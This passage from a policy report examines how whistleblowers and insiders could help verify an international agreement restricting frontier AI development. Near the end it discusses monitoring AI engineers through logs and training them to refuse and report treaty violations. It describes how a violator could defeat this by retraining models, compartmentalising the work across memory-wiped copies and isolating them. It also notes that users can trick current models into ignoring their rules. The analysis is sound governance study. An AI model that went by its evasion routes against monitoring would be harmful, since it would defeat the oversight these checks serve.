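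However, an electrician who wires a secret data centre may think it is an ordinary one. Clear rules would help. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A technician who knew the limit and had a list of monitored sites could recognise a breach by counting chips, without judging whether a model was dangerous.

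The verifier could also approach some specialists individually. Deceiving the verifier's equipment might require hardware security experts, and there are few of them. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200.

### Routine visits to the verifier

A hostile government may film its AI staff at work and have hidden access to their computers. Ordinary tools for private communication, such as encrypted connections or the anonymity network Tor, were not designed for people under this much surveillance. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employees visit a building that the verifier has physically secured, perhaps an office near their own.

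The agreement would require the inspected party to send relevant employees there periodically. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had reported something. If the inspected party stopped sending people, that could count as a violation.

The inspected party might omit people who know of the violation from the list, or send impostors. The verifier could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their job requires, and check whether the number of employees is normal for the work. An honest visitor might also mention that a colleague was missing. Some companies have too many employees for all of them to visit. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000, so the verifier might see only the most relevant ones. The others could still report over the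 internet if nobody watches them closely.

Choosing which employees meet the verifier could matter as much as motivating them to report. Suppose that ten of a project's 500 employees know of a violation, and that each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a private meeting. If the verifier meets all 500, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the verifier meets only a random fifth of them, the chance falls to about 10%, and incentives would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 25% to bring it back to 40%. Incentives will not help if the inspected party keeps all ten out of the meetings.

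Even if many people visit, a report may still point to its source. If the verifier asks about a building that only ten employees know of, the government has ten suspects. The verifier could protect the whistleblower by waiting until a satellite image or another check gave it a separate reason to ask, though the violation would continue in the meantime.

Employees may also care who interviews them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews, mainly because the inspected party would worry less about these interviewers stealing its secrets. An employee might also find it easier to confide in someone from a neutral country than in an official from a rival one.

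### Checking an employer's declarations

During a visit, an employee could check whether the inspected party had told the verifier the truth. In one version, the inspected party loads a personal computer with its training code and a record of how it divided its computing power between projects. The employee reads the parts related to her work. A representative of each side stays in the room, but neither can see the screen.

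The verifier receives only a cryptographic hash, not the code itself. The hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files, so the verifier can use it to check that the claims match those the inspected party has made elsewhere. This would stop the inspected party from showing its staff an accurate declaration and giving the verifier a false one.

If a declaration lists 6,000 chips for a training run and an engineer who worked on it remembers using 10,000, she only has to report the difference. That is probably easier than accusing her colleagues of breaking a treaty. But if the violators kept her project lawful and declared it accurately, she would find nothing wrong.

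The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, also presents whistleblower protection as a way for employees to credibly confirm their employers' claims. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk companies regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. An employee who knew of such research would then have to lie in writing instead of just staying silent. But a company could easily find five employees who didn't know about the research and could sign honestly.

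### Limits on disclosure and awards

States will not let their AI staff talk to foreign inspectors if they expect to lose their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose. The employee could describe a violation in general terms and tell the verifier where to look, but could hand over models, data or code only through technology that keeps them confidential. The two sides could also agree on which questions the verifier may ask, so that employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

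A written list of permitted disclosures would also protect employees, who would be in a stronger position than the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. But a general description is hard to prove without documents, so the verifier would need the power to investigate it.

Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone independently confirms their allegations, so that employees have less reason to invent them. The US securities regulator has a similar safeguard, but it can demand records from the companies it investigates, whereas the verifier of an AI agreement might need the accused government's permission to enter a building. If the government refused, an honest whistleblower might never be paid.

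Scher recommends the American securities programme as a direct model for AI awards. But if a state broke an AI agreement, there might be no fine to share, so the other members would need to set up a fund in advance and decide how much to pay for each kind of report.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe. The agreement would ban the largest training runs and some AI research.

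The draft would protect anyone who gives a member state or the coalition credible information in good faith about an actual, attempted or planned violation. This includes employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of the report. Members of the agreement would have to:

- prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment, travel restrictions and the cancellation of visas;
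- treat contracts that forbid such reports as void, including nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements;
- provide secure reporting channels, with the option of anonymity;
- offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents and help them travel safely.

These protections are wider than those in the American bill discussed earlier, which does not mention visas. They would also have stopped OpenAI from using its 2024 exit agreement against someone who reported a violation of the treaty. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty, but a government already hiding a forbidden project might be willing to commit a second, smaller violation.

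Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for the asylum clause. A 1949 law let the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Both laws set the number of places before anyone applied, unlike the offer to Iraqi scientists, which came too late. But the draft doesn't specify which country would take a particular whistleblower. Scher and colleagues also think states may need to amend or supplement the Refugee Convention so that reporting an AI violation clearly qualifies someone for asylum.

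The draft leaves out financial awards. Scher and colleagues considered them but warned that awards might look like paying citizens to "defect on their own countries". Governments might well object more to foreign payments than to protection, because they could portray anyone who accepted the money as a spy. Scher supports awards in his own 2026 paper, so he seems to regard this as a political difficulty rather than a reason to reject them.

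Two other clauses could discourage insiders from reporting. The coalition's technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received. If a Chinese engineer told it about a secret Chinese project, her own government might therefore get a copy of her report. The body would have to protect her identity, but details of the project could reveal it. She would be safer reporting directly to another member state, which the draft also allows.

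Under the second clause, a whistleblower's report could lead to an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the coalition's executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. To keep insiders' trust, the council should not let a member vote on an inspection of itself.

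### What "highly feasible" means

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of whistleblower programmes and interviews as high and estimates that states could design and introduce them in less than a year. Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technological obstacle. They also assume strong political will, comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. The rating therefore shows that willing states could open a reporting office quickly, but it does not estimate how many people would use it.

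Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, and point to their long use elsewhere. They add that insiders can report breaches of commitments too vague for a machine to measure. But most of the successful programmes described in earlier sections worked inside a country whose government wanted the reports. The verifier of an international AI agreement would need reports from countries whose governments might want to prevent them.

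Other researchers put more weight on hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes calls for verification equipment in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides trust. If states signed such an agreement soon, they might have to rely heavily on insiders and inspectors until this equipment was ready.

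### Whether a loyal few could keep the secret

The first section left open whether incentives could overcome a violator's major effort to keep staff loyal and uninformed. The argument that the violator could succeed has three steps.

1. The violator can choose who knows. This has good historical support, since the officers who ran the Soviet military's biological weapons work kept quiet for decades. But careful selection sometimes fails, even in intelligence agencies, as the cases collected by Beri and Baker show.
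2. Incentives do not work on people who know nothing. This is true by definition.
3. A few people are enough to commit a serious violation. The evidence for this depends on the violation. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

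However, developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments on a few chips fail at large scale, so a violator who wanted one of the world's best models would eventually need many more chips, and people to install and run them.

The first reply to the violator's case is that hiding a large project takes extra people. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state building a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. The state might have to hire one of the few companies with such experience, and that company's staff could report the project. Building underground instead would probably still cost more and involve more people than building an ordinary data centre. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and a few interviews, not on a known case of a hidden AI data centre.

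The second reply is that combining several checks forces a violator to involve more people. If the verifier measures a data centre's power use and tracks chips from the factory, the violator needs people to falsify the measurements and divert the chips. In the leak model discussed earlier, each extra accomplice makes exposure more likely. But nobody has tested this with AI, because most of the equipment does not exist yet. One trusted expert might also be able to defeat several checks, so a violator might need fewer accomplices than the argument assumes.

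The third reply is that people a violator chooses for their loyalty must stay loyal for as long as the project lasts, and routine visits would give them repeated chances to change their minds. If Alibek had met privately with a foreign inspector every few months, he might have spoken before 1992. That is only a guess from one case, and a government could keep people like him off the list.

An agreement could also try to make loyalty a reason to report. Scher suggests that national leaders publicly call secret work on forbidden AI a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, and encourage people to report it. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. After an order like this, an employee who reports a violation can say she is obeying her country's leaders. A government that planned to cheat might make the same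 statement to look honest, but its staff could still take it seriously.

Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit researchers for a secret project. A researcher who received a real offer would not know whether it was a trap, so the safest response would be to refuse and report it. This would make it harder for violators to hire strangers, although they could still use people they already trusted.

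The replies are most convincing for a secret data centre with thousands of chips, which needs builders, suppliers and a lot of electricity. They are least convincing for a false safety report or a small research project, which ten loyal people might be able to carry out. Scher and colleagues accept that a small effort to develop a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. An agreement that relied on insiders should therefore avoid rules that a handful of people could break unnoticed, or check those rules in other ways.

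### When AI systems do the research

Automation could make small secret teams more capable. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure.

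Neither figure measures how many fewer people would know of a violation, because a person who supervises AI systems may understand a project better than one who writes a small part of the code. As a rough example, suppose that 100 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 63%. If AI systems replaced 26 of those people, the chance would fall to about 52%, and if they replaced 90, it would fall to just under 10%.

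Some people would probably remain even if AI systems did all the research. Baker and colleagues mention leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee AI systems. As automation advances, the verifier should therefore meet more technicians and construction workers and teach them what a violation looks like.

Scher points out that automation could also make some checks easier, because monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. However, copies of an AI system are hard to detect, especially small ones that run on ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest storing logs of what AI systems do when they help develop AI or make chips, and giving a trusted verifier access to the logs. They think this would take one to five years to develop. It would not help with systems that the verifier did not know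 about.

Developers could also train AI systems, which have no career or family to protect, to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement might require all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it.

The main weakness is that people control the training, so a violator could remove the behaviour or never add it. Baker and colleagues reply that whoever did this could become a whistleblower. But one or two trusted engineers might be enough to do it.

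The behaviour would also be hard to make reliable. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing AI systems that dependably refuse to help break treaties would take "1–100?" years. Users can still trick current models into ignoring their rules, and existing tests cannot show how a model will behave when its developer wants to hide something.

Even a reliable AI whistleblower would know only what its operator let it see. A violator could divide the work among thousands of copies, give each a harmless explanation and erase its memory afterwards, which would compartmentalise the work more strictly than any employer could with people. It could also run the copies in a data centre with no outside connection, so that their reports could not reach anyone outside.

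False alarms would be another problem. If AI engineers completed ten million tasks a year and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the verifier would receive 1,000 false reports a year. It would need people or other AI systems to sort them, and could easily miss a real warning.
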